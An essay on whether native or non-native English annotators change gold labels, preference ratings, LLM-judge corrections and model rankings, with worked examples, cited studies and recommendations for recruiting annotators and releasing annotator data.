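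*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the better of two classifiers still scores higher on labels with errors if the error rate is the same for every item and below a certain limit, and the errors favour no particular wrong label. It also proves that no other kind of label error guarantees this for all classifiers and data.

Annotators with weaker English probably don't meet that condition, since they should make more mistakes on idioms than on plain sentences. Suppose a test has 100 comments. Model A gets six more of the idiomatic comments right than model B, and B gets four more of the plain ones right, so A leads by two points. If annotators mislabel 30% of the idiomatic comments at random and none of the plain ones, A's expected advantage on the idiomatic comments shrinks from 6 to 2.4, while B's advantage on the plain ones stays at 4. B is now expected to lead by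 1.6 points, even though the annotators' errors on the idiomatic comments were random.

### A consistent difference can reverse the order

Suppose native speakers mark 40 of 100 comments as attacks, and non-native speakers mark 30 of those 40. One model copies the native speakers' labels exactly, and another copies the non-native speakers' labels.

| Labels used for scoring | Model that copies native speakers | Model that copies non-native speakers |
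|---|---|---|
| Native speakers' | 100% | 90% |
| Non-native speakers' | 90% | 100% |

The ranking reverses, and on a subjective task neither set of labels has to be wrong.

Only the ten disputed comments can change the gap between the two models. When the models disagree on one of these comments, changing its label swaps which one is right and moves the gap by two points. Here the gap moves by 20 points, from a ten-point lead to a ten-point deficit. A lead of more than 20 points could not reverse.

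Real models agree on many disputed items, so the gap between their scores usually changes less. If one model flags seven of the ten disputed comments and another flags five, switching from native to non-native labels lowers the first model's score by four points and leaves the second's unchanged. A three-point lead for the first model would become a one-point deficit, but a ten-point lead would shrink only to six.

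In the Wikipedia data, the groups' rates of "attack" labels differed by about 5.6 percentage points. As a rough guide, if their gold labels differed by that much, all in one direction, the gap between two models' scores could change by up to 11 points.

In a mixed pool, the result could depend on one annotator. If each group were unanimous on the ten disputed comments, six native speakers would outvote five non-native speakers on all of them, and replacing one native speaker with a non-native speaker would flip all ten labels. In practice, members of the same group disagree with each other, so the gold labels would change more gradually.

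### What happens in real benchmarks

Al Kuwatly and colleagues' classifiers are the closest real counterpart to the two copying models, because each kind learned from one group's labels and was scored against both native and non-native speakers' labels. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels scored highest on both test sets. Those trained on mixed labels beat those trained on non-native speakers' labels on the native speakers' test set, but lost to them on the non-native speakers' set. These gaps in F1 were only 0.015 and 0.008, so another sample of annotators might not reproduce the reversal.

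The ranking of models can also change with who writes the prompts. In Reusens and colleagues' study, Claude 3 Sonnet beat GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku on food reviews by native speakers but lost to both on those by non-native speakers. The gaps were only one or two points each time, which could easily be due to chance.

Research on label errors in general suggests that they rarely change the order of models whose scores are far apart. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a coding benchmark, summarises several such results. When researchers improved the tests in HumanEval, another coding benchmark, models' scores fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, but only a few models changed order, and those were nearly tied. Correcting the labels in the full test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image datasets, did not change the rankings.

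*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how rankings of image models can change. The researchers removed correctly labelled images one at a time, so that images whose labels had been corrected made up more of the test. According to *BigO(Bench)*, the small model ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the share of these corrected images had risen by six percentage points. The larger models were better at reproducing systematic errors in their training labels, which raised their scores on test labels with the same errors.

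Something similar could happen with language background. If only native speakers, or only non-native speakers, label both the training and test data, a model gets credit for learning their labelling habits as well as for understanding the text.

Annotators' English may still be only a minor source of wrong labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious benchmark items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land traces the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from earlier datasets and ambiguous items with no single defensible answer. Replacing non-native annotators with native speakers would not fix the first two problems.

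### Whose ratings do labels and models match?

The most direct evidence on existing systems comes from Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*. They recruited volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. The volunteers rated the acceptability of 300 actions, such as "telling a woman what to do", or judged whether 300 statements were hate speech. The study collected 16,299 ratings from 1,096 people from 87 countries.

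Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each item, then correlated the averages with the datasets' original labels and with models' outputs.

| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptability of actions** | 7,338 ratings | 2,157 ratings |
| Original labels (Social Chemistry) | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Delphi | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| **Hate speech** | 3,622 ratings | 1,020 ratings |
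| Original labels (Dynahate) | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Rewire API | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| HateRoBERTa | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Perspective API | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Every dataset and model matched native speakers better than non-native speakers, but the models ranked in the same order with both groups, apart from a tie for last place. The gaps between models changed more than their order did. Rewire led Perspective by 0.27 with native speakers but by only 0.07 with non-native speakers, so a researcher who relied on non-native speakers would have much weaker grounds for choosing Rewire.

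Santy and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and their p-values test whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether the two groups differ. For the Dynahate labels, treating the 300 statements as independent gives rough 95% intervals of 0.64 to 0.75 for native speakers and 0.37 to 0.54 for non-native speakers. These intervals are too narrow because the calculation leaves out variation from the choice of annotators and assumes that both groups rated every statement.

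Part of the difference comes from the number of ratings. Each hate speech statement had about twelve ratings from native speakers but only 3.4 from non-native speakers, and an average of fewer ratings is noisier. If the native speakers had also given only 3.4 ratings per statement, a standard formula for the reliability of averages suggests their correlation with Dynahate would have been about 0.62 instead of 0.70. That accounts for a third of the gap. For the acceptability labels, the same adjustment lowers the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.73.

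The non-native speakers' correlation was about a third lower than the native speakers' for Dynahate and Rewire, but nearly the same for Perspective. Because noise should reduce all of a group's correlations by the same proportion, this suggests that the Dynahate labels match something specific to native speakers' judgements. Dynahate's original annotators were mostly British native speakers, so the cause could be their country as much as their language.

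The items were also harder than usual. Santy and colleagues picked actions marked as controversial in the original dataset, and statements from the Dynahate rounds in which people wrote subtler hate speech. An ordinary test set would probably produce smaller differences.

However, correlation does not detect a uniform shift in ratings. If non-native speakers rated every statement half a point less hateful than native speakers did, the correlations would not change, but a model that answers yes or no could still gain or lose many points of accuracy. The study therefore provides little evidence about the lower rate of "attack" labels that non-native speakers gave in the Wikipedia data.

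Other comparisons measure only the labels, not model scores. *A Report on the Complex Word Identification Shared Task 2018* (2018) describes a competition to predict which English words and phrases readers find difficult. Native speakers agreed with each other at least 84% of the time and non-native speakers at least 83%, but the two groups agreed with each other only 70% of the time. A system could therefore score very differently on the two groups' labels. The systems' ranking might not change, though, because they might all lose about the same amount. Language background should matter more here than in most labeling tasks, because the labels record which words the annotators themselves thought were hard.

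### Preferences between chatbots

Many rankings of chatbots depend on people's preferences instead of labels. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers from "terrible" to "perfect". They recorded each person's English proficiency:

| Self-reported English | Participants |
|---|---|
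| Native speaker | 886 |
| Fluent | 405 |
| Advanced | 160 |
| Intermediate | 42 |
| Basic | 7 |

Kirk and colleagues' main analysis compares participants by region, not by level of English. For example, llama-7b fell seven places in the ranking among participants from Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven places among those from Africa. But only 60 participants came from Asia and 118 from Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

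Other researchers could use the published ratings to rank the models separately for the 886 native and 614 non-native speakers. They would have to account for country, because Kirk and colleagues recruited large samples from the United States and Britain to match those countries' populations, and for topic, because participants chose what to talk about. One model, zephyr-7b, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations.

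Participants rated how well written models' answers were separately from how factual and helpful they were, so researchers could also use the data to test whether non-native speakers overlook faulty writing. But the data are of little use for studying weak readers, because recruitment required fluent English and only 49 people described their level as intermediate or basic. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the same people, has almost the same share of native speakers (59.6%).

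*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used the PRISM data to compare the preferences of seven reward models with those of different groups of people, including groups by English proficiency. Reward models learn to predict human preferences and then guide the training of language models. How closely the preferences matched depended mainly on the choice of reward model. For all participants combined, the models ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. Small differences between groups could still matter, because training depends on which answer a reward model scores higher, not on the exact score.

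Even a slight difference between groups of annotators could reorder models that are nearly tied. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranks 28 models by people's preferences, weighted to match the populations of the United States and Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, but many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. A panel of non-native speakers might well rank those models differently, but a second panel of native speakers might too.

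A better test of quality ratings would have many people with different first languages rate the same texts. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses an archive of 140 English essays by learners, each rated by 80 trained raters with diverse first languages. Researchers could copy this design with essays by language models and check whether each first-language group's average scores rank the models in the same order.

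### Automatic judges checked by one group

An automatic judge that researchers check against human grades can inherit the standard of whoever supplied those grades.

The panels that supply human labels are often small. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) had three undergraduates, all fluent in English, check whether models' answers matched reference answers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) had three graduate students check 50 items per task. The annotators' first language probably matters little in either case, because the first task has a reference answer and the second concerns descriptions of parts of a neural network. It would matter more if they had to rate politeness or style.

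*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed the test that was used on the graduate students' labels. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge match the remaining annotators. The judge passes if it has the advantage over at least half of the annotators. If all the annotators are native speakers, passing is good evidence that the judge could replace one of them, but no evidence that it could replace a non-native speaker.

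A language model used as a judge could also reproduce native readers' attitudes to non-native writing. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compares how native Japanese raters and language models score emails by native and non-native writers. A model whose scores closely match those raters' scores may still predict poorly how other learners of Japanese would react to the emails.

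Statistical correction does not remove this dependence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to adjust the share of answers that a judge accepts. Researchers use human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of bad answers it rejects). The corrected share is:

(judge's share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

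Suppose native raters find 60 of chatbot A's 100 replies polite, and non-native raters find the same 60 polite plus ten more. A judge that reproduces the native raters' labels marks 60 replies as polite. If its errors are measured against the non-native labels, its sensitivity is 60 ÷ 70, or 0.857, and its specificity is 1, so the corrected share of polite replies is 0.60 ÷ 0.857, or 70%. If the native labels are used instead, the judge has no errors and the share stays at 60%. The correction is exact in both cases, but the result is the share of replies considered polite by whichever group supplied the labels.

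Comparing two chatbots adds another problem. Suppose both groups find the same 64 of chatbot B's replies polite.

| Polite replies out of 100 | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Native raters, and the judge | 60 | 64 |
| Non-native raters | 70 | 64 |
| Judge, corrected with A's error rates for both | 70 | 75 |

Non-native raters prefer A, but the corrected judge puts B ahead because the correction wrongly assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity for both chatbots. The judge misses ten polite replies from A and none from B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers justify any calibration shared between models and warns that a modest remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

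An automatic judge can reverse human readers' ranking of models, but there is not yet evidence of such a reversal between native and non-native readers of English. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared native speakers' and automatic judges' ratings of text in Bashkir, a language spoken in Russia. The judges rated GPT-2 base's Bashkir as more correct than that of the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while the native speakers rated it as less correct. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.462 with the native speakers' on grammar but only 0.162 on correct use of the language. Current models are far better at English than at Bashkir, so such a large failure is less likely in English.

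LLM judges can also disagree with people about many individual answers and still produce a similar ranking. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) summarises an evaluation in Indian languages in which people and an LLM judge compared pairs of answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.49, but the two resulting leaderboards had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.76. If there were no ties, the leaderboards put 88% of the pairs of models in the same order. Disagreements tend to cancel out over many answers unless they consistently favour one model.

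*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models' labels with people's on four tasks and found no clear bias towards any gender, race or level of education. The models' labels were sometimes closer to those of majority groups and sometimes closer to those of minority groups. The comparison did not include first language or English proficiency, but researchers could repeat it with any dataset that records them.

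## Who is recruited, how are the groups balanced, and should only native speakers label?

For about three quarters of annotation tasks, researchers don't describe the annotators' language skills. When they do, the annotators are mostly native speakers. Using only native speakers makes most sense when the question is whether text sounds native. For tasks with a right answer, a test open to everyone is a better filter. For judgements such as offensiveness, it is usually best to recruit a deliberate mix of annotators and report results for each group.

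### What papers report about annotators' language

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at leading venues for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The papers described 2,667 annotation tasks. Only 24.0% of these came with information on how well the annotators knew the language of the task. The counts in the appendix come to slightly less, 23.7%:

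| Annotators' proficiency | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 506 | 19.0% |
| Non-native | 65 | 2.4% |
| Mixed | 53 | 2.0% |
| Medium | 9 | 0.3% |
| Not reported | 2,034 | 76.3% |

The categories are rough. "Non-native" includes annotators whom a paper calls fluent, or places at B2 or C1, without calling them native. The three undergraduates in *Flaw or Artifact?*, who were "fluent in English", would count as non-native even if they had spoken English since childhood. Annotators counted as native if their ethnicity matched the language of the task. The categories don't separate annotators who passed a test from those who described themselves as fluent. The figures also cover all languages, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not record each dataset's language.

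The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted this information from the papers. To check it, the researchers coded 72 tasks by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. On language proficiency, the model matched the agreed answer for 84.4% of the tasks compared (alpha 0.641), while two people coding independently had matched each other for 77.5% (alpha 0.549). The model was therefore about as reliable as a person, but it was still wrong on about one task in six.

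If those errors are mostly in one direction, the 24% could be several percentage points off. The researchers also warn that reporting may look better than it is because they searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

Reporting has improved. According to the appendix, the share of tasks for which papers gave language information rose from 17.6% in 2018–2021 to 26.2% in 2022–2025, and the number of mixed pools rose from 5 to 48. Papers on subjects such as hate speech and humour were somewhat more likely than others to state that annotators were native speakers, but still did so in fewer than 35% of cases.

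Researchers gave less detail overall about human evaluations of models' outputs than about building datasets, and more often left out how they had recruited, trained and paid the annotators. This may be because a dataset is a paper's main product, while a human evaluation often supports a single claim near the end. But that claim may be that one model beats another, and readers then have little information for checking whether the choice of annotators affected the result.

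### Filters, tests and years abroad

Researchers using the crowdsourcing platform Prolific can filter participants by first language, fluent languages, nationality, country of birth and country of residence. Prolific verifies age and current residence, but relies on participants to report their languages. It warns that English fluency is not guaranteed unless researchers filter for it. Only the questions about age and residence are compulsory, so a language filter excludes anyone who skipped the language questions.

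Prolific's filters for first language and fluent languages are easy to misuse. According to Prolific's *How do I prescreen for participants who are fluent in multiple languages?*, selecting English and German under "fluent languages" finds people fluent in either one. A researcher can find German speakers with fluent English by choosing German as the first language and English as a fluent language. Selecting only "fluent in English" admits both native and non-native speakers, in whatever proportion they sign up.

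Participants cannot see which filters a study uses, which makes it harder to get into a particular study by lying. Researchers can also repeat the filter question inside the study. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes such a check on 104 people recruited through Prolific, 97 of whom gave an answer that matched the filter, although the question concerned personal experience of issues such as immigration, not language. If 7% of native and 7% of non-native speakers were in the wrong group, a real ten-point gap between the groups would appear as 8.6 points.

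Other projects require test scores or other evidence of language proficiency. The 13 graduate students in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) had to be native English speakers or have scored at least 125 in English on China's university entrance exam and at least 500 on the country's College English Test. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which evaluates machine translation, all the raters were native Russian speakers. The 35 professional translators had verified C1 or C2 English, and the 82 in-house assessors had shown C1 English on a standardised test. The expert annotators for *MENLO* had a 30-minute language interview.

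When a task concerns culture, researchers often also require annotators to have lived in the relevant country. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether automatic judges detect cultural errors, required its 44 annotators to have spent at least half their lives there. *CulturALL* (2026) accepted native speakers, or near-native speakers with more than five consecutive years of residence and study in the language community. Its English annotator was a Chinese national who had studied the language for twenty years and lived among its speakers for five. Its Japanese annotator had studied the language for ten years but had only one year of residence, so the rule seems to have been flexible.

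Nationality alone is weaker evidence of an annotator's language background. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), for example, lists 21 British, 15 American and 6 South African annotators among its 61, but a South African may have grown up speaking English, Zulu or both.

### What one AI developer publishes about its raters

Outsiders may be unable to learn anything about the language background of the people who rate a company's models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores what Anthropic disclosed about its Claude 4 models. Anthropic told the Stanford researchers that it gets human-generated data from internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details were proprietary. Anthropic received no points for identifying those sources or for describing the workers' pay, location and protections. None of these criteria covers language,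 so Anthropic could have met all of them without disclosing how well its raters knew English.

Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, also has a section on crowd workers. (A system card describes a model's training and safety tests.) ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, reproduces the passage. These workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic requires the platforms that employ them to pay fairly and follow safe workplace practices. The passage contains nothing about the workers' first language or English level.

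The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that outside vendors vetted them. Those vendors may well have tested people's English, but without published figures, outsiders can't check whether native and non-native raters preferred different answers.

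### A pool of native speakers and a pool without any

For *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) had five Prolific participants label each of 498 comment threads from banned Reddit communities. English was a primary language for 99.75% of the annotators. The same share had British nationality, and 99.26% were born in the United Kingdom.

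The percentages fit a pool of 405 people, in which 0.25% is one person. That person's language and nationality are missing because they had withdrawn consent. Everyone else in the pool was therefore British and listed English as a primary language, sometimes alongside another language such as Urdu or Thai. (The profiles are not perfect, since one annotator's age is given as between 120 and 130.)

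These labels are reasonable evidence of how British native speakers see the comments. They cannot show whether other people would see the comments differently, or whether a difference would come from language or country. Although the annotators shared a native language and a country, their average kappa for agreement on whether a comment inappropriately targeted someone was only 0.36. It was 0.58 among the three researchers, who had trained for the task and labelled a small part of the data.

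By contrast, the annotators in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) were 24 linguistics students, of whom 15 were native speakers of German, six were from Spain, two were Russian and one was Turkish. Working in pairs, they labelled whether each sentence from a set of English TED talks expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it was an emotion, a judgement of someone's behaviour or an appreciation of a thing.

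The students' agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative had an average alpha of 0.38, and their agreement on the three types had alphas between 0.19 and 0.23. Imamovic and colleagues list the lack of native speakers as a problem and partly attribute the low agreement to the students' English. But students at C1 and C2 also disagreed. One labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as appreciation and the other as judgement, though neither is likely to have misunderstood it. The guidelines did not specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies, and the pairs never discussed their disagreements.

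The gold labels came from a senior researcher who was also a non-native speaker, with C2-level English. Because the study included no native speakers for comparison, it cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the students' English.

Both teams could have learned more if people from the missing group had labelled a small share of the same items. In a dataset of 5,000 items with three labels each, having three people from that group label 500 of the items would add 1,500 labels to the original 15,000, or 10%.

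### Three kinds of balance

Researchers can balance an annotator pool by recruiting equal numbers of native and non-native speakers, by collecting equal numbers of labels from each group on every item, or by matching the pool to the people who will use the model. A pool can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Suppose researchers recruit ten native and ten non-native speakers, and send each comment to three of the 20 people at random. The groups are equal in size, but never on any one comment:

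| Annotators on a comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Three native | 10.5% |
| Two native, one non-native | 39.5% |
| One native, two non-native | 39.5% |
| Three non-native | 10.5% |

About a fifth of the comments get labels from only one group. This matters most when the groups consistently disagree. Suppose the test includes 40 idiomatic comments that every native speaker would call an attack and no non-native speaker would. Majority voting would label about 20 of them "attack" and 20 "not an attack", depending only on who labeled each comment. A model that always matched the native speakers' labels would be marked wrong on about half of the 40, and so would one that always matched the non-native speakers' labels.

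Recruiting equal numbers of learners and native speakers may not even produce equal numbers of labels overall. In Yoo and colleagues' study, learners took about 1.6 times as long per item as native speakers. If ten people from each group worked at those speeds for the same number of hours, native speakers would supply 62% of the labels and be the majority on about 68% of comments with three labels. Limiting how many items each person can label would equalize the totals, but each comment would still get a random mix of the two groups.

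To balance the annotators on each item, researchers have to reserve places for each group, such as three for native speakers and three for non-native speakers. If the groups disagree completely, the vote is tied at three to three. A tie is inconvenient for anyone who needs a single gold label, but it is more informative than a two-to-one vote that could have gone the other way with a different mix of annotators.

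Balancing each item also makes it easier to match the users. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users are non-native speakers. All three native annotators call a comment an attack, but only one of the three non-native annotators does. Counted equally, four of six votes (67%) are for "attack". Weighted to match the users, the result is:

(0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 33%) ≈ 47%

The gold label changes to "not an attack" without any new labels. Other researchers could apply different weights for a different group of users. The weighted result is less stable, though, because each non-native annotator's vote now counts for 27 percentage points.

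To represent a chatbot's users, an annotator pool must match their English proficiency as well as their share of native speakers. If most of the non-native users read at B1, a pool of C2 annotators does not represent them, even if it has the right share of non-native speakers.

Groups can also differ in how researchers recruited them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how people and models interpret "they". Its first participants were local students who had done well in linguistics classes. Nearly all spoke English as a second language, although such work normally prefers first-language speakers as experts. The researchers then used Prolific to recruit first-language speakers, 41 self-described linguists and 25 non-linguists. They can therefore compare native speakers with and without training, but a gap between the local students and the Prolific linguists could come from language,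 age, payment or the quality of their training.

Researchers already correct imbalances in traits other than language. For *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), researchers first hired 21 annotators who were fluent in English and had some teaching experience. They then added seven men and seven people aged 50 or older to improve the mix of gender and age. The study had seven batches of conversations with five annotators each, so every batch could include one person from each added group. The same method would work for a missing language group.

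### The best case for each recruitment rule

The case for recruiting only native speakers is largely practical. A first-language filter is easy to apply, and researchers don't have to choose an English test or worry about how well it measures proficiency. Native speakers are also faster and, on average, somewhat more accurate. Yoo and colleagues question hiring only native speakers partly because they are hard to recruit for many languages, but that argument is weak for English. If a model will mainly serve native speakers, their judgements also matter most.

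Supporters of a proficiency test can argue that researchers should select for the skill they need. A fair test applies to everyone, so it admits a Dutch professor who reads English all day and excludes a native speaker who reads carelessly. It also gives each annotator a score that other researchers can compare with the labels. A native-only rule doesn't allow that comparison, because it records every annotator as native.

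Deliberately mixing native and non-native speakers lets people check whether the two groups label differently. If both groups label the same items and agree, there is less reason to worry about who was in the pool, and if they disagree, readers can see where and by how much. A pool with only one group can't provide this evidence, however careful its annotators are.

### Which rule suits tasks with a right answer?

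For these tasks, a native-only rule excludes too many good annotators. Learners' majority votes in English were about as accurate as native speakers', and the gap between individual learners and individual native speakers was small compared with the differences an easy entry test can detect.

The best test is usually a sample of the task itself, because people can fail at name tagging or entailment for reasons unrelated to English. But a short test can pass people who often get the task wrong. On a test with ten questions and a pass mark of 70%, like the one for the Wikipedia comments, someone who is right 90% of the time will almost always pass, but someone who is right only 60% of the time will still pass 38% of the time. With 30 questions and the same pass mark, the weaker annotator's chance of passing falls to 18%. Researchers also need to check the answer key, since an error in it penalises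 people who read the question correctly.

Questions such as whether "run" is a noun have the same right answer whoever labels them, so there is no reason to publish separate gold labels for native and non-native annotators. Comparing the two groups on some shared items is still useful, because the items on which they differ are good candidates for review. Some of the differences will come from misreadings and others from mistakes in the gold labels.

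Recruiting non-native speakers with different first languages also helps. If a German speaker misreads "eventually" as "possibly", the meaning of the German "eventuell", annotators with other first languages can outvote them.

### Which rule suits judgements of offence, tone and emotion?

Researchers can use labels from a native-only pool to show how native speakers judge a comment, as long as they present the results that way. The results become misleading when researchers describe a model's score against those labels simply as its accuracy at detecting offensive language.

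A pool of mostly non-native speakers has the same limitation. The 16 annotators in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) were all men from the same country with some training in machine learning, and most were non-native speakers with professional English. Their judgements of what is toxic could differ from other people's for any of those reasons. Recruiting native speakers instead would not solve the problem if they were also all men from one country with similar training.

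A proficiency test is useful here only if it tests understanding. Researchers can ask what "go play in traffic" means, since an annotator who does not know cannot judge the comment properly. They should be more careful about asking whether a borderline comment is an attack and rejecting everyone who gives the "wrong" answer. That would select annotators who share the researchers' standards, and could remove the difference that a mixed pool is meant to reveal.

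The best approach is therefore to test candidates' comprehension first and then recruit a mix of native and non-native speakers. Researchers can publish how often each group chose each label, score every model against both groups' labels, and report whether the ranking changes. If it does, they have to decide whose judgements the model should follow, which they can't do just by recruiting more annotators.

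The main objection is cost, because three labels from each group cost twice as much as three in total. Results from small groups are also easy to overinterpret. For example, a result from four non-native speakers, all from Brazil, is weak evidence about non-native speakers in general. When money is short, having both groups label the same part of the data is better than including a single non-native speaker on every item.

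### Which rule suits judgements of fluency?

The case for using only native speakers is strongest when the question is whether a sentence would sound natural to native speakers, because asking them is the most direct way to find out. They are also more likely to notice small errors such as missing articles.

But being a native speaker is not enough. Raters also need to understand the scale, and they should know the variety of English they are judging, because a sentence that sounds natural in Mumbai may sound odd in Chicago.

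Non-native speakers can do this work if they pass a suitable test. Most of the non-native speakers in Dąbrowska and colleagues' study scored within the native speakers' normal range at spotting errors in written sentences, and a native-only rule would have excluded them all. A vocabulary test such as LexTALE would be the wrong way to select them, because someone can know thousands of words and still miss a wrong verb ending. The test should instead contain sentences with and without small errors, and native speakers should take it too.

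A mixed panel is less useful for a single fluency score. If native speakers rate a text 3 out of 5 because it sounds unnatural, and non-native speakers rate it 5 because it is clear, the average of 4 describes neither reaction. It would be better to score naturalness and clarity separately. Native speakers, or people who have passed the error test, can judge whether the text sounds natural, and non-native readers at the relevant level can judge whether it is easy for them to follow, which native speakers may be poor at predicting.

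### What should a dataset record and release?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers report basic details for every annotation task, including how researchers recruited and trained the annotators, how many people labelled each item, the annotators' language proficiency, expertise and pay, and any quality control. For subjective tasks, they also recommend reporting details such as the annotators' age, gender, nationality, country of residence and political orientation. They ask for substantially more detail about human evaluations of models.

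A single line on proficiency is not enough to check for language bias. Other researchers would need most of the following:

| What to record | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every individual label, with a random code for the annotator and one for the item | Compare the groups on the same items, and keep each person's labels together |
| First language or languages, and the age at which the person began English | Separate native speakers, bilinguals and later learners |
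| English level, and the test or question that measured it | Compare native and non-native speakers at the same level |
| How often the person uses English, and what kind | Test whether familiarity with slang or formal prose matters |
| The country where the person grew up, and current residence | Look for effects of country |
| How items were assigned, including any batches | Check whether one group got harder items |
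| The entry test, the pass mark and the number of people excluded | See whom the rules kept out |
| Each model's answer to each item | Score the models again on each group's labels |

Reusens and colleagues already collected several of these details. Riedler and colleagues did too, and their summary of first languages allows for mixed upbringings, such as English and Asante Twi, which a yes-or-no question would not capture.

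Individual labels are the most important item on the list, because majority votes alone do not show who was outvoted. A summary such as "half of our annotators were native speakers" does not help, because it does not show which half labelled which items.

Privacy limits how much researchers can release about annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues present Haber and colleagues' study of online attacks as an example of thorough reporting. The study describes the nationality, ethnicity, languages, gender and age of its 14 annotators, including one person from Flores and one from Sumatra, but it gives separate totals for each trait, so readers cannot assemble anyone's full profile. If every label came with the annotator's profile, someone who knew the person from Flores could look up which comments that person had called attacks.

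Even a large pool can have few annotators who share the same combination of traits. Five first languages, three levels of English, two genders and four age bands make 120 possible profiles, so in a pool of 100 people, many annotators would be the only one with their profile.

Researchers can reduce the risk by releasing only the traits that matter for the check and merging rare ones. Prolific hides the exact number of eligible participants when it is below five, and a dataset could apply a similar minimum to each combination of traits. These limits rule out some analyses. For example, a column with only "native" and "non-native" still allows the main comparison, but it cannot show that German speakers misread a particular word.

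Some researchers avoid the risk by collecting less information. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did not ask its graduate student volunteers for any identifying information, although their tasks included rating toxicity. This protects them well. In a reasonably large pool, annotators would usually remain anonymous even if they were asked for their first language and broad English level. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution against pressing people for sensitive details that are unnecessary or unsafe to collect. Language is often less sensitive than politics or religion, but it can reveal someone's ethnicity.

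Annotators should know before they start what researchers will publish, and should be able to withdraw. Data from platform profiles may also become unavailable. In Barbarestani and colleagues' pool, one person had revoked consent, and the employment status of about 20% of annotators had expired. Researchers can avoid relying on these profiles by including a short language questionnaire, with its own consent form, in the study.

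When full annotator profiles are too revealing to publish, researchers can share them under a confidentiality agreement. They can also keep the profiles private and publish how many native and non-native speakers chose each label for each item. These counts are enough to compare the groups on the same items and to rescore models, but not to test whether a few unusual annotators caused the difference between groups. To test this, the dataset's owners could run other researchers' code on the private data and release only the results.
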